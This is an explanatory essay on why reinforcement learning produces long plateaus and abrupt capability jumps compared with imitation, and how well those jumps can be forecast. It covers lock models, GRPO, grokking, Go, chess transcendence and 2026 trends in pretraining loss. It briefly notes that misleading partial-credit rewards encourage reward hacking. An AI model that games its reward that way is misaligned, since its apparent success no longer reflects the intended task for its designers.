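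Other ways of weighting the rewards run into the same limit. Maximum likelihood reinforcement learning divides the reward signal by p, which in theory would turn it into the imitation signal and cut the wait to 10 units. But *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that with G attempts, the method maximises a weighted sum of pass@k for k below G. With G = 16, this weighting gives a wait of about 670 units. DAPO discards groups that give no learning signal and samples replacements, which avoids wasted updates but cannot produce a success on a problem the model never solves.

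The timing also depends on chance because of sampling. Of many identical agents with the same lock, one in twenty would have its first success within about 32 groups of 16, while another one in twenty would still have had none after about 1,870. An engineer who knew p exactly could still be wrong about when a particular run would start to improve rapidly.

Bay and Yearick tested their formulas in a simulation with 6,000 problems, each with a single log-odds parameter like the lock in this model. GRPO raised the success rate on the hardest problems, while a version without the division stalled on them. They also applied the formulas to recorded success rates on 215,608 math problems and found that 44% of groups of 8 would be silent, some because the problem was too hard and some because it was too easy.

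The effect also appears in large models. Decugis and colleagues, mostly at Meta, trained a 35-billion-parameter model on software repairs. Without normalisation, most of the gain came from problems the model already solved about half the time. This agrees with the earlier theoretical model's p(1 − p), which is largest at one half. Rules that favour rare successes moved the effort to harder problems.

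### What the one-skill model leaves out

The agent in this model learns one thing from one kind of feedback. Real training differs in ways that mostly shorten the wait. For example, learning to solve one problem may raise the success rate on another. If practice on a three-wheel lock taught the agent something about four-wheel locks, it might start the harder lock at p = 0.01, and the wait would fall to about 108 units. This kind of transfer is probably the main reason RL on large collections of problems works at all.

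Designers can also add an exploration bonus, which is extra reward for trying something unfamiliar. On the lock, a perfect bonus would stop the agent from repeating failed codes, so it would find the right one within 10,000 attempts. The bonus would not help the agent choose which codes to try first, so the search could still be long.

Partial credit makes a much bigger difference. Suppose the lock clicks whenever a wheel is right, and the agent gets a reward for each click. If each wheel is its own skill with a starting probability of 0.1, plain policy gradient needs about 22 units to raise the chance of opening the lock to one half, compared with 10,017 when the agent is rewarded only for opening the lock. But many important tasks give no signal of partial progress, or only a misleading one that encourages reward hacking.

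The demonstrations in the model are always correct. If one in five showed a wrong code, the average push on the log-odds would be 0.8(1 − p) − 0.2p, or 0.8 − p, and imitation would stop improving once p reached 80%. The reward learner would start improving much later but would still reach 100%. Imitation may also look smoother here than it is in practice because the model has a single parameter. Schaul and colleagues cite earlier work showing that networks with several layers can also plateau under supervised training, and researchers have seen abrupt learning in pretraining.

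### Many jumps can make a smooth curve

Averaging over a model's skills can hide abrupt jumps, just as pooling different models can. Suppose 1,000 different locks have starting probabilities that give waits spread evenly between 0 and 10,000 units. Each lock still goes from 10% to 90% in about 27 units, so only about three are in that range at any moment. Nearly all the others are close to 0% or 100%. The average over all the locks rises in almost a straight line, by about one percentage point every 100 units.

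Other mixtures of difficulties give other smooth curves. A hard problem with starting probability p₀ takes a time close to 1/p₀ to solve, so the problems still unsolved at time t are roughly those with p₀ below 1/t. If the share of problems with p₀ below x is proportional to √x, the unsolved share shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, and quadrupling the training time halves it. Decugis and colleagues describe a law of the same form for repeated attempts by a fixed model, where the share of problems unsolved after k attempts falls as a power of k, again because the problems vary in difficulty.

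This helps to explain how learning can be abrupt even though developers often report smooth curves. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) fits the average training reward of three language models with a three-phase curve that starts slowly, and the curve explains at least 91% of the variation. The models may still have learned individual problems abruptly. Averaging over runs can also hide jumps, so Schaul and colleagues recommend looking for plateaus in the learning curves of individual runs.

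The average rises smoothly only if the jumps come at different times. If all 1,000 locks depended on one missing skill, they would all open together and the average would jump too. A designer worried about one particular ability, such as breaking into a certain kind of computer system, also gets little warning of when it will arrive from an average over 1,000 other tasks.

### Skills that compete for the same parameters

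In a neural network, many skills share the same parameters, so an update that improves one skill may make another worse. Schaul and colleagues studied how this interference combines with scarce reward. In their smallest example, an agent sees one of two signals, chooses between two actions, and earns a reward if the action matches the signal. One parameter sets how strongly the agent prefers the first action regardless of the signal, so increasing it helps with one signal and hurts with the other.

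If J₁ and J₂ are the success rates for the two signals, the average update gives

dJ₁/dt = 2J₁²(1 − J₁)² − J₁(1 − J₁)J₂(1 − J₂)

and the same equation with the subscripts swapped for J₂. The first term has the same form as the one-skill model, and the second is the damage caused by learning the other signal. Take J₁ = 0.05 and J₂ = 0.3. The first term is then about 0.0045 and the second about 0.0100, so J₁ gets worse even though training is trying to improve it. Meanwhile J₂ rises at a rate of about 0.078. The better skill keeps improving until the agent has nearly mastered it and its updates fade. Only then can the weaker skill recover, and by then it may have fallen so low that it hardly ever earns a reward. The total score rises, goes flat for a long time, and rises again.

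Schaul and colleagues solved this case exactly, for averaged updates and very small steps. If the agent starts with low success rates on both signals, one skill is more likely than not to begin by suppressing the other. They also proved that supervised training of the same network has no plateaus, although the two skills interfere just as much. Giving each signal its own parameters largely removes the plateaus too. The long plateaus therefore occur only when the skills interfere and the agent learns only from its own successes.

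For larger cases, they relied on simulation. With eight signals, most learning curves looked like staircases, and each plateau took exponentially longer to escape than the one before. They hypothesized that plateaus in Atari games might have the same cause. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, collecting pellets, avoiding ghosts and eating ghosts could be competing skills. But they noted that many deep RL systems learn complex tasks without any visible plateau.

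### When every decision has to be right

The wait also depends on how many decisions the agent must get right before it earns any reward. *The RL Perceptron* (Patel, Lee and colleagues, 2023) analyses a very simple network that makes T yes-or-no decisions in each episode. A second network, the teacher, determines the correct answers. In the basic version, the learner earns a reward only if all T decisions match the teacher's, and it gets no information about which ones were wrong.

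Let P be the chance that a single decision is correct. Without penalties, the rate at which the learner's parameters come to resemble the teacher's contains the factor P^(T−1), because a correct decision earns no reward unless the other T − 1 are correct too. An untrained learner has P = 0.5, so for T = 12 the factor starts at 1/2,048. It rises to 0.31 by the time P reaches 0.9. The expected reward plateaus and then jumps rapidly, and the plateau gets longer as T increases. The same network has no plateau when it learns from labelled examples.

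Patel and colleagues also studied ways to shorten the plateau. A penalty for failed episodes gives the learner a signal from the start, but a large penalty can trap it at a mediocre level. A more lenient rule, which rewards the learner for getting at least n of 13 decisions right, speeds up early learning but lowers final accuracy. They found the same trade-off in a version of Pong and in the video game Bossfight, where agents with four lives learned faster than agents with one but finished worse.

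The equations come from heuristic methods in statistical physics, not a rigorous proof, though they closely matched simulations of a network with 900 inputs. The model is also simpler than most real tasks because the learner's decisions don't affect what it sees next. The two game experiments tested the trade-off between speed and accuracy, not the plateau.

*Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) shows that long tasks need not stall learning. In its model, an agent makes a series of moves and gets most of its reward at the end, if it has stopped close to a target. The learning time hardly depends on the number of moves, but it grows exponentially with the number of dimensions the agent moves in, and even faster with the initial distance between the agent's average endpoint and the target. Learning takes about 53 times as long if that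 distance is five target-widths instead of four, where the width includes the random scatter of the agent's movements.

This fits the perceptron result. The agent's final position is the sum of its moves, so a later move can make up for an earlier mistake, whereas one wrong decision makes the perceptron fail the whole episode. Learning stalls because few of the available behaviours earn a reward. Adding steps makes the stall worse when every step has to be right, as in a combination lock or a chain of exploits.

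Vastola and Rajan also found a case in which the exponential wait disappears. When the target's position varied widely from one episode to the next and the agent could observe cues about it, the agent's parameters grew temporarily during training. This made its movements more varied, which had the same effect as extra exploration. The learning time then grew only polynomially, even though the designers had not ordered the tasks. Vastola and Rajan solved the model mathematically and checked it with simulations, but did not test it on large networks.

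### Gaps between easy and hard problems

Language-model developers usually train on problems of many difficulties at once. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies how the spacing between those difficulties affects learning. It analyses a simplified, single-attention-layer version of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Each problem gives a starting state and L instructions for the model to carry out in order. The model can already follow any single instruction, so RL only has to teach it which instruction to look up at each step. It earns a reward of 1 if the final state is right.

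Let Δ be the gap between the probability of the right next state and the probability of an unrelated one. Huang and colleagues proved that, for a problem with L steps, the reward is close to Δ^L, apart from a small contribution from lucky guesses, and the training signal is roughly proportional to Δ^L(1 − Δ). If Δ is 0.9, Δ^L is 0.59 for a 5-step problem but only 0.009 for a 45-step one. Longer problems also tend to start with a smaller Δ, because the model has more instructions to choose from. Beyond a certain length, the signal for an untrained model is exponentially small, and RL on long problems alone makes almost no progress. Supervised training on worked solutions still makes progress because it corrects every step.

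Training on problems of mixed lengths can get RL past the barrier. The model learns from short problems to look up the right instruction, and the same skill raises its success rate on longer ones. Huang and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum because the model moves from easy problems to hard ones without anyone ordering them. How smoothly it moves depends on the ratio between successive lengths.

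With a moderate ratio, the longer problems start to produce rewards while the model is still learning from the shorter ones, so it moves from one level to the next without a long plateau. With a very large ratio, the model has to become almost perfect at the shorter problems first. By then they provide only a weak signal, and the reward on the next level stays near zero for a long time. During this plateau, the model's lookup skill continues to improve through training on the short problems, but no score shows the improvement. Once the success rate on the longer problems reaches 1%, it rises to 99% comparatively quickly.

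Grokking in RL is a long plateau near zero reward followed by a rapid rise to near-perfect success. The term first described supervised networks that generalised long after they had fitted their training data. Researchers have since reported the RL version in a coding experiment with a language model.

The theorems apply to the simplified transformer as the number of possible states grows very large, so Huang and colleagues also ran experiments. In a small synthetic version, the model learned 5-step problems easily but stalled when it trained only on 15-step problems or only on 45-step problems. It progressed much more smoothly when it trained on all three lengths together. When it trained on only 5-step and 35-step problems, its performance on the 35-step problems stayed near zero until the run ended.

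Two language models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Base, trained on multiplying whole numbers, with a reward only for an exactly correct answer. The smaller model passed 90% within 100 updates when it trained on 3-digit or 4-digit numbers alone, but it scored zero on 5-digit numbers throughout 1,000 updates. The larger model learned 4-digit, 5-digit and 6-digit multiplication in separate runs, and its ability carried over to numbers of up to nine digits. With the same reward and the same kind of problem, one model can therefore stall while another learns quickly, as the one-skill model would predict if the larger model started with a higher p.

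Training on mixtures of problem sizes went much as the theory predicts. When the numbers of digits were close together, the models learned the sizes one after another and made some progress even on the hardest. With wide gaps, such as 4, 10 and 18 digits for the larger model, performance on the next size up plateaued for a long time, and performance on the hardest size stayed at zero. These runs are good evidence that gaps in difficulty cause stalls in real language models, but weaker evidence about the jump that should follow, because the models still couldn't solve the hardest problems when training stopped.

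The experiments also varied only one kind of difficulty. Hard problems in mathematics or programming may need knowledge or methods that easy ones do not, so practice on easy problems may help less. In games, self-play can supply the intermediate tasks.

### Simple policies before better ones

Stages can also arise because a learner prefers simple policies until it has enough data to justify a complicated one. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, developed this idea mathematically. Their theory compares policies by regret and complexity. Regret, G, is the gap between a policy's expected reward and the best possible one. Complexity, λ, roughly measures how precisely the network's parameters have to be set for the policy to work. After n episodes, the learner favours the policy with the lowest value of

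nG + λ ln n

where smaller terms are left out. Because n grows faster than ln n, a simple policy with high regret can win at first and lose later. Suppose a better policy has 0.1 less regret than a simple one but a complexity 100 higher. The two are level when n / ln n = 100/0.1 = 1,000, which happens at about 9,100 episodes. The odds depend exponentially on the difference between the two values, so the switch is very abrupt. At 8,000 episodes the learner favours the simple policy by a factor of about e⁹⁹, and at 10,000 it favours the better policy by about e⁷⁹.

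The theorem assumes an idealised Bayesian learner, which keeps track of every possible parameter setting and reweights them all as data arrives. Real training adjusts a single network in small steps, and Elliott and colleagues say the exact relationship between the two is still an open problem. They also assume that the total reward in an episode never exceeds the best expected reward from its starting position, which holds in tasks without randomness but not in many others.

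To see whether ordinary RL behaves similarly, the researchers trained a network to guide a mouse to a piece of cheese on an open 11-by-11 grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner more often than anywhere else. The mouse first learned to move up or left at random. It then learned to head for the top-left corner, picking up the cheese if it was on the way, and finally to go straight to the cheese wherever it was. Each policy lasted for a long stretch of training before quickly giving way to the next. If training had stopped in the middle stage, the mouse would have resembled the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin to the end of the level.

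Across 25 runs, the estimated complexity averaged about 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third, and it rose sharply whenever the regret dropped. Under some other training settings, agents skipped the middle stage. The results support the theory's prediction that policies progress from simple and poor to complex and good, but only in one small task. Researchers first developed the theory for supervised learning, where it predicts similar stages, so it gives no reason to expect larger jumps from reward than from imitation.

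## How far learning by imitation is gradual

Elliott and colleagues' theory predicts stages in supervised learning as well as in RL, so it does not support the common view that imitation improves gradually and RL jumps. That view combines three claims, any of which could be false on its own: that an imitator cannot surpass the people it copies, that its skill rises along a smooth curve, and that its designers can forecast the result. The best evidence on the first claim comes from the board game Go, because researchers trained the same kind of network by imitation and by RL.

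### The limit set by human play

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, four games to one. Its now-famous Move 37 in the second game placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals would hardly ever play in that position. AlphaGo's model of human play gave the move a probability of about 1 in 10,000 (Metz, 2016, *In Two Moves, AlphaGo and Lee Sedol Redefined the Future*).

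That model was a neural network trained by imitation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes training it on 30 million positions from an online Go server, until it could predict the human player's move 57% of the time in positions it had not seen. AlphaGo used this network to suggest moves, then searched through possible continuations. A second network, trained on games the program played against itself, estimated the chance of winning from each position. The search could select a move that the imitation network rated as unlikely, as it did on Move 37. A program that only sampled moves from the imitation network would have played Move 37 about once in 10,000 tries, with nothing to favor it over other moves that people rarely make.

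Still, a move can be within human ability even if a model of typical players gives it a low probability. In the fourth game, Lee turned the position around with a surprising move of his own, the 78th. Metz reports that AlphaGo had also estimated the chance of a person playing that move at 1 in 10,000.

A controlled comparison the next year provides stronger evidence. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a new program, AlphaGo Zero, entirely by self-play, starting from random moves. They also trained a network of the same design to predict moves in human games, and let both players search before each move. The human-trained player was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours of training. By 36 hours it was stronger than the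 version that had beaten Lee, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to none.

The team nevertheless reported that AlphaGo Zero's strength rose smoothly throughout training. Go is therefore good evidence that an agent trained on reward can surpass the people it might have copied, but not that reward makes progress abrupt. Self-play probably explains the smoothness. An agent that plays an equally strong opponent wins about half its games, so it has successes to learn from at the start, unlike an agent facing a combination lock.

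The way AlphaGo Zero learned also blurs the line between the two methods. After each search, the program had a probability π(a) for every legal move a, with more weight on moves that had turned out well in the search. Training then adjusted the network's own probabilities p(a) to minimise

−Σ π(a) ln p(a)

together with terms for predicting the winner and keeping the parameters small. This is essentially the imitation loss from behaviour cloning, with the program's own search as the demonstrator. The search was a much better player than the network alone. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, which trained for 40 days, rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means winning about ten games for each one lost. As the network improved, so did the search that it was copying. Human game records offer no such moving target, so the limit in the comparison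 came from the fixed set of demonstrations and not from the imitation formula.

AlphaGo Zero also learned skills in an order that was hard to foresee from human experience. Human beginners learn early about ladders, zigzag sequences in which one player chases a group of stones across the board, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only much later in its training. Even with a smooth graph of its overall strength, a designer who expected it to learn in the usual human order would have misjudged which skills it had.

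In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) make the general case for learning from reward. They accept that imitating people can reproduce many human skills to a competent level, but argue that imitation alone probably can't produce superhuman ability across many important tasks. One reason is that high-quality human data is running out. Another is that new theorems and inventions lie outside existing human knowledge, so there is no record of them to copy. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes formal mathematical proofs. It started from about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians, then generated about 100 million more through RL, with a proof checker to score them. As in Go, any attempt can be scored automatically. The argument is weaker in fields where answers are hard to check, because an agent may not be able to learn from its own experience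 which attempts were good.

### Imitators that outperform their demonstrators

Silver and Sutton's argument does not rule out an imitator becoming better than any one person it copied. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Transcendence* that this happens in chess. They trained transformers on records of online games by players rated below a set maximum. The models capped at 1,000 and 1,300 both played clearly above those ratings when made to choose their most probable moves.

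The explanation is that many players' mistakes can cancel out. Suppose that in some position, 40% of the players in the data find the best move, and the other 60% divide equally among ten poor moves. A perfect imitator gives the best move a probability of 0.4 and each poor move 0.06. If it picks moves at those rates, it plays only as well as the average player. Engineers can sharpen the choice by lowering a setting called the temperature, τ, which changes each probability p(a) to

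p(a)^(1/τ) / Σ p(b)^(1/τ)

where the sum runs over all moves b. At τ = 1 nothing changes. At τ = 0.5 the best move's share becomes 0.16 / (0.16 + 10 × 0.0036), or 82%, and at τ = 0.25 it exceeds 99%. Lowering the temperature amounts to holding a vote among the demonstrators and playing the winner.

Voting helps only when people make different mistakes. If the 60% had all chosen the same poor move, lowering the temperature to 0.5 would have cut the best move's share from 40% to 31%. Zhang and colleagues attributed the failure of their model trained on players rated up to 1,500 to surpass those players to a lack of diversity in the games. They also proved that, in their setting, an imitator that samples at a temperature of 1 cannot beat its best demonstrator.

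A vote among human players would never have chosen Move 37. If the most popular human move in that position had a probability of 0.3, it was 3,000 times as likely as Move 37, and lowering the temperature to 0.5 would have made it 9 million times as likely. This suppresses rare moves whether they are blunders or discoveries, because the imitator has no measure of quality apart from popularity.

Demonstrators can also know different things. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to outperform demonstrators besides averaging out their errors. A model can use whichever demonstrator is best at a given question, or it can combine knowledge that no single demonstrator had put together. Both matter for language models. A base model copies the writing of doctors, programmers and chemists, so it can answer a range of questions that no individual could,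 without needing to exceed any expert in that expert's own field.

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, raised a deeper objection to the idea of a limit. His example is a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by the primes themselves. The page's author could start with the primes and simply multiply them. A model reading from left to right sees the product first, and has to factor it to predict what comes next. Perfect prediction can therefore require more ability than the writer had. Yudkowsky did not expect language models to factor large numbers this way, and the objective only rewards such skills if training can find them. But the example shows that we can't infer the limit of an imitating system from the abilities of its demonstrators.

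### Abrupt learning without any reward

The experiments with Pythia models showed that an ability can appear between two neighbouring checkpoints in pretraining, where no reward is involved. Baherwani and colleagues examined what had changed inside those models. In a sequence-repeating task, some attention heads, the components that select which earlier tokens to use, had been spreading their attention almost evenly. Around the time of the jump, one head began to attend to the previous token and another to the token the model needed to copy. The task required both behaviours. The researchers saw similar changes in other tasks, such as working out which of two people named in a sentence is receiving something.

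In ordinary text, nobody knows in advance what the right attention pattern is, so the team also built an artificial task with a known answer. The model receives 16 random bits and has to produce another 16. Each output bit depends on three of the input bits. It is 1 if an odd number of those three are 1, and 0 otherwise. The model is given examples of inputs and correct outputs, but not the rule. A small transformer with one layer and eight attention heads learned the task in a series of plateaus and sharp drops in loss. Each drop came when the model learned which three input bits determine one more output bit. The order and timing of these drops varied between runs with different random starting points.

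This task is hard for an imitator because, like the combination lock, it offers no partial credit. There are 560 ways to choose three bits from 16. A model that uses only two of the three relevant bits predicts the output no better than a coin flip, because the third bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and changing it reverses the answer. The model's loss on that output stays at about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, until it finds all three bits, and then falls to nearly zero.

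The one-skill comparison of learning speeds leaves out this difficulty because it assumes that a demonstration directly raises the probability of the right action. That is true of a lock with a single code. When every example has a different answer, a demonstration gives the answer but not the method, so the imitator has to search for it. Baherwani and colleagues tested whether attention was the obstacle by nudging the model's attention towards the correct bits, and the model then learned the task smoothly and almost at once.

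Longer inputs made the jumps more pronounced. In a second task, models predicted the next state of a row of cells, each of which changes according to its neighbours. With the number of tokens per training step held constant, they learned smoothly when each example was short but abruptly when it was long. With 512 cells, the model made no progress until the researchers adjusted its attention, after which it learned immediately. In the bit task with 32 inputs, models could still learn when each output depended on very few or nearly all of the inputs, but not when it depended on an intermediate number. A model learning by imitation can therefore stall for an entire training run, as an RL agent can.

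Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, report an abrupt change early in the training of a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, which learned to predict Shakespeare's plays one character at a time. They sampled the model's text throughout training, counted correct and incorrect words, tracked average word length and vocabulary, and compared the spread of the word counts with what independent random events would produce. These measures changed together when the model's output turned from fragments into recognisable words. The usual loss curves did not show the change.

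This evidence is weaker than that from attention patterns. It comes from one small model and one collection of text, and counting whole words creates a threshold like the one in the ten-step task. Hong and Hong chose continuous statistics partly to avoid such thresholds, but several of those statistics still depend on whether the model has produced a complete word. In the bit task, by contrast, the loss itself falls abruptly.

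As with the thousand locks, many abrupt gains could add up to the smooth loss curves of large pretraining runs. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) develop this idea for imitation in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. Suppose that prediction depends on a very large number of separate skills, and that a network learns each one all at once, in order of how often they are needed. Suppose also that the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k². After the network has learned n skills, the loss from the missing ones is proportional to the sum of 1/k² over all k above n, which is close to 1/n. After 1,000 skills, learning the next one reduces this loss by only about 0.1%.

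A skill that is very important to people may be rare in the training text, so learning it would hardly change the average loss. This account is a hypothesis about large models, but it holds on a small scale in the bit task, where the total loss is the sum of 16 separate drops.

### Forecasts of loss and forecasts of ability

The average loss is easier to forecast than the performance of most AI systems. The pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the imitation loss averaged over all the tokens in a test text, using natural logarithms. A loss of 0.91 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.91), or 40%, for the correct token, and a loss of 0.76 corresponds to 47%.

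In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that this loss falls as a power of the number of parameters, the amount of data and the computing power used in training. For compute, C, the relationship was roughly

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where C₀ is a constant. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cuts the loss by about 11%. Engineers can fit such a curve to small, cheap runs and extend it to a large one.

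OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's performance before finishing the model, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Engineers accurately predicted the model's final loss on the company's own code from runs that used no more than a ten-thousandth of the compute. They also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems of various difficulties, using runs with at most a thousandth of the compute. Those forecasts were good for most groups of problems, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. This record is unusually strong because the designers themselves made numerical forecasts in advance.

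The same report describes an ability that extrapolation from smaller models would not have predicted. In a task called hindsight neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible, regardless of whether it won. Larger models had been getting worse at this, until GPT-4 reversed the trend. The comparison does not separate pretraining from the later stages of GPT-4's training, so imitation may not fully explain the reversal. But an engineer who had forecast the loss perfectly would still have expected GPT-4 to continue the decline.

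### The break of 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published a much longer record of loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which argues that developers should track loss and use it to inform shared safety standards. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

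The fall was uneven. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of 13 base models, measured on a fixed set of OpenAI's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.90 to 0.76 would take more than six years at the earlier rate and about 11 months at the later one. The size of the acceleration depends on how one draws the lines, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times.

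This break occurs between successive models, not within one training run, so it is only an apparent counterexample to the claim that imitation is gradual. Each of the 13 points is a finished model, and OpenAI's staff could change the data, the network and the amount of compute between one point and the next. In the bit task, the loss dropped without anyone changing anything. We can't tell from the published record whether any individual run had sudden drops, because a smooth run would produce the same point on the graph.

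The most ordinary explanation for a sudden drop in loss is that several years' improvements arrived together. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and started to improve again with GPT-5.3. The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it produced a model called Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research producing results at once. If research advances steadily but reaches the product in one release, the loss stays flat and then drops steeply. gw presents this as the default explanation, not as an established fact.

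Changes in data could account for much of such a break. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of public training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had made training 12 times as compute-efficient, and better recipes 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, they are equivalent to about 44 times as much compute, which by the 2020 formula would lower the loss by about 17%, close to the drop from 0.91 to 0.76. The comparison is rough because Patel and Han scored their models on benchmarks and covered six years of progress, and OpenAI also had more compute by 2026. Still, it shows why a scaling law can work well for one recipe and fail across releases. The law describes a single curve, and new data or methods move the model to a different one.

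The graph plots loss against calendar time, which makes it hard to tell these causes apart. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. If the points fell on a single smooth curve, the break would reflect a sudden increase in compute. If the recent models lay well below the curve for the older ones, OpenAI would have found better data or methods.

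The measurements may also be misleading. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not be corrected for this. If a new tokenizer divides the same code into 10% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the code equally well has a loss per token about 11% higher. At these levels that is about 0.1, more than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An uncorrected change would hide progress during the flat years and exaggerate the later break. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the graph's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it had little test data.

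Even a reliable forecast of a model's loss doesn't show what the model will be able to do. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Pachocki has now made a forecast of this kind, according to overfeed.news, which reports that he expects further transformative capabilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.7. At the faster of METR's two rates, loss could fall from 0.76 to 0.69 in five or six months. But a forecast of transformative capabilities is hard to score unless the forecaster names them.

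### Capability gains that the loss misses

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, answered Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and setting out the weaknesses of loss as a measure. Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that the pretraining loss does not depend on the RL stage at all. Models with nearly the same loss can therefore differ a great deal in ability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports his figures for four OpenAI models, with their scores on a general capability index called AECI:

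| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI trained the reasoning models o1 and o3 heavily by RL to work through problems at length before answering. They scored 15.5 and 22 points above GPT-4o, although all three models had almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss but scored only 10 points above GPT-4o. Because the losses of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 are so close, pretraining is unlikely to explain much of the difference in their scores. However, the later stages of training differ in more than the amount of RL, and reasoning models also produce many more tokens per answer.

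Scores rose more gently across Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. Gains from later training can therefore be fairly gradual from one release to the next, even if each model learned to solve particular problems abruptly.

Across the whole field, the best score on a similar measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up*. Epoch AI notes that this roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on RL. The timing is only weak evidence that these changes caused the speedup, since OpenAI did not release the first version of o1 until that September.

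The reverse happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss improved suddenly but METR's researchers, Techkoll reports, found no matching change of pace in either the Epoch index or METR's own index. They suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so benchmark scores can rise without a lower loss, and a lower loss need not make them rise faster. METR published this as a tentative note. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The two series use different test data, so one can compare their slopes but not their levels.

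These records do not support the view that progress from pretraining is steady and every surprise comes from RL. OpenAI's loss departed from its trend while the capability indices stayed on theirs, and the reasoning models became more capable while the loss did not change. A forecaster who tracked only one of these measures would have missed a large change in the other.

### Copying a teacher that learned from reward

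Imitation can also transfer a capability that emerged suddenly in another model. In distillation, engineers train a student model on a teacher model's output. If the teacher acquired a skill through a long search for reward, the student can learn it without repeating that search.

In 2025, DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by the reward-trained DeepSeek-R1, and gave these students no RL of their own. A student with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, with one attempt each. A base model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly by RL solved 47.0%. Pass@k tests would be needed to tell whether such students gain abilities that their base models lacked, but their scores rose quickly and by a large amount through imitation alone.

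The engineers could expect this gain because they had already tested the teacher. Other designers may have less warning. Text collected from the internet includes writing by other companies' reward-trained models, and NVIDIA deliberately includes records of agents at work in its midtraining data. A base model may therefore acquire habits and skills that originated in RL, even though its designers have trained it only to predict text.

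Imitation and reinforcement learning still differ in where new abilities can come from and how long they take to appear. An imitator can combine its demonstrators' knowledge and avoid their individual mistakes, but it has no way to recognise a good action that almost none of them took. Reward can single out such an action, as AlphaGo's search did with Move 37. When success is rare, an RL agent can also take a long time to learn what a demonstration would show at once, although an imitator that has to discover a hidden rule may take just as long. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average loss from runs ten thousand times smaller, a better forecast than anyone made for a particular skill under either method.

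## Game-playing agents and strategies their designers did not foresee

Even people who built an agent's entire environment can find it hard to predict a particular skill the agent will develop. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI designed a simulated arena and trained agents to play hide-and-seek in it. The agents found a way to use the arena that the researchers had not known was possible. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) describes the arena, the training and the order in which new strategies appeared.

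### The arena and the training

Each game has one to three hiders and one to three seekers, in a square area with three to nine boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. Agents can move, grab an object in front of them, and lock an object in place so that only their own team can unlock it. A game lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers cannot move and no agent earns a reward, which gives the hiders time to prepare. At each later step, the hiders get +1 if all of them are out of the seekers' sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. An agent that strays too far outside the area gets −10, but no part of the reward depends on boxes or ramps.

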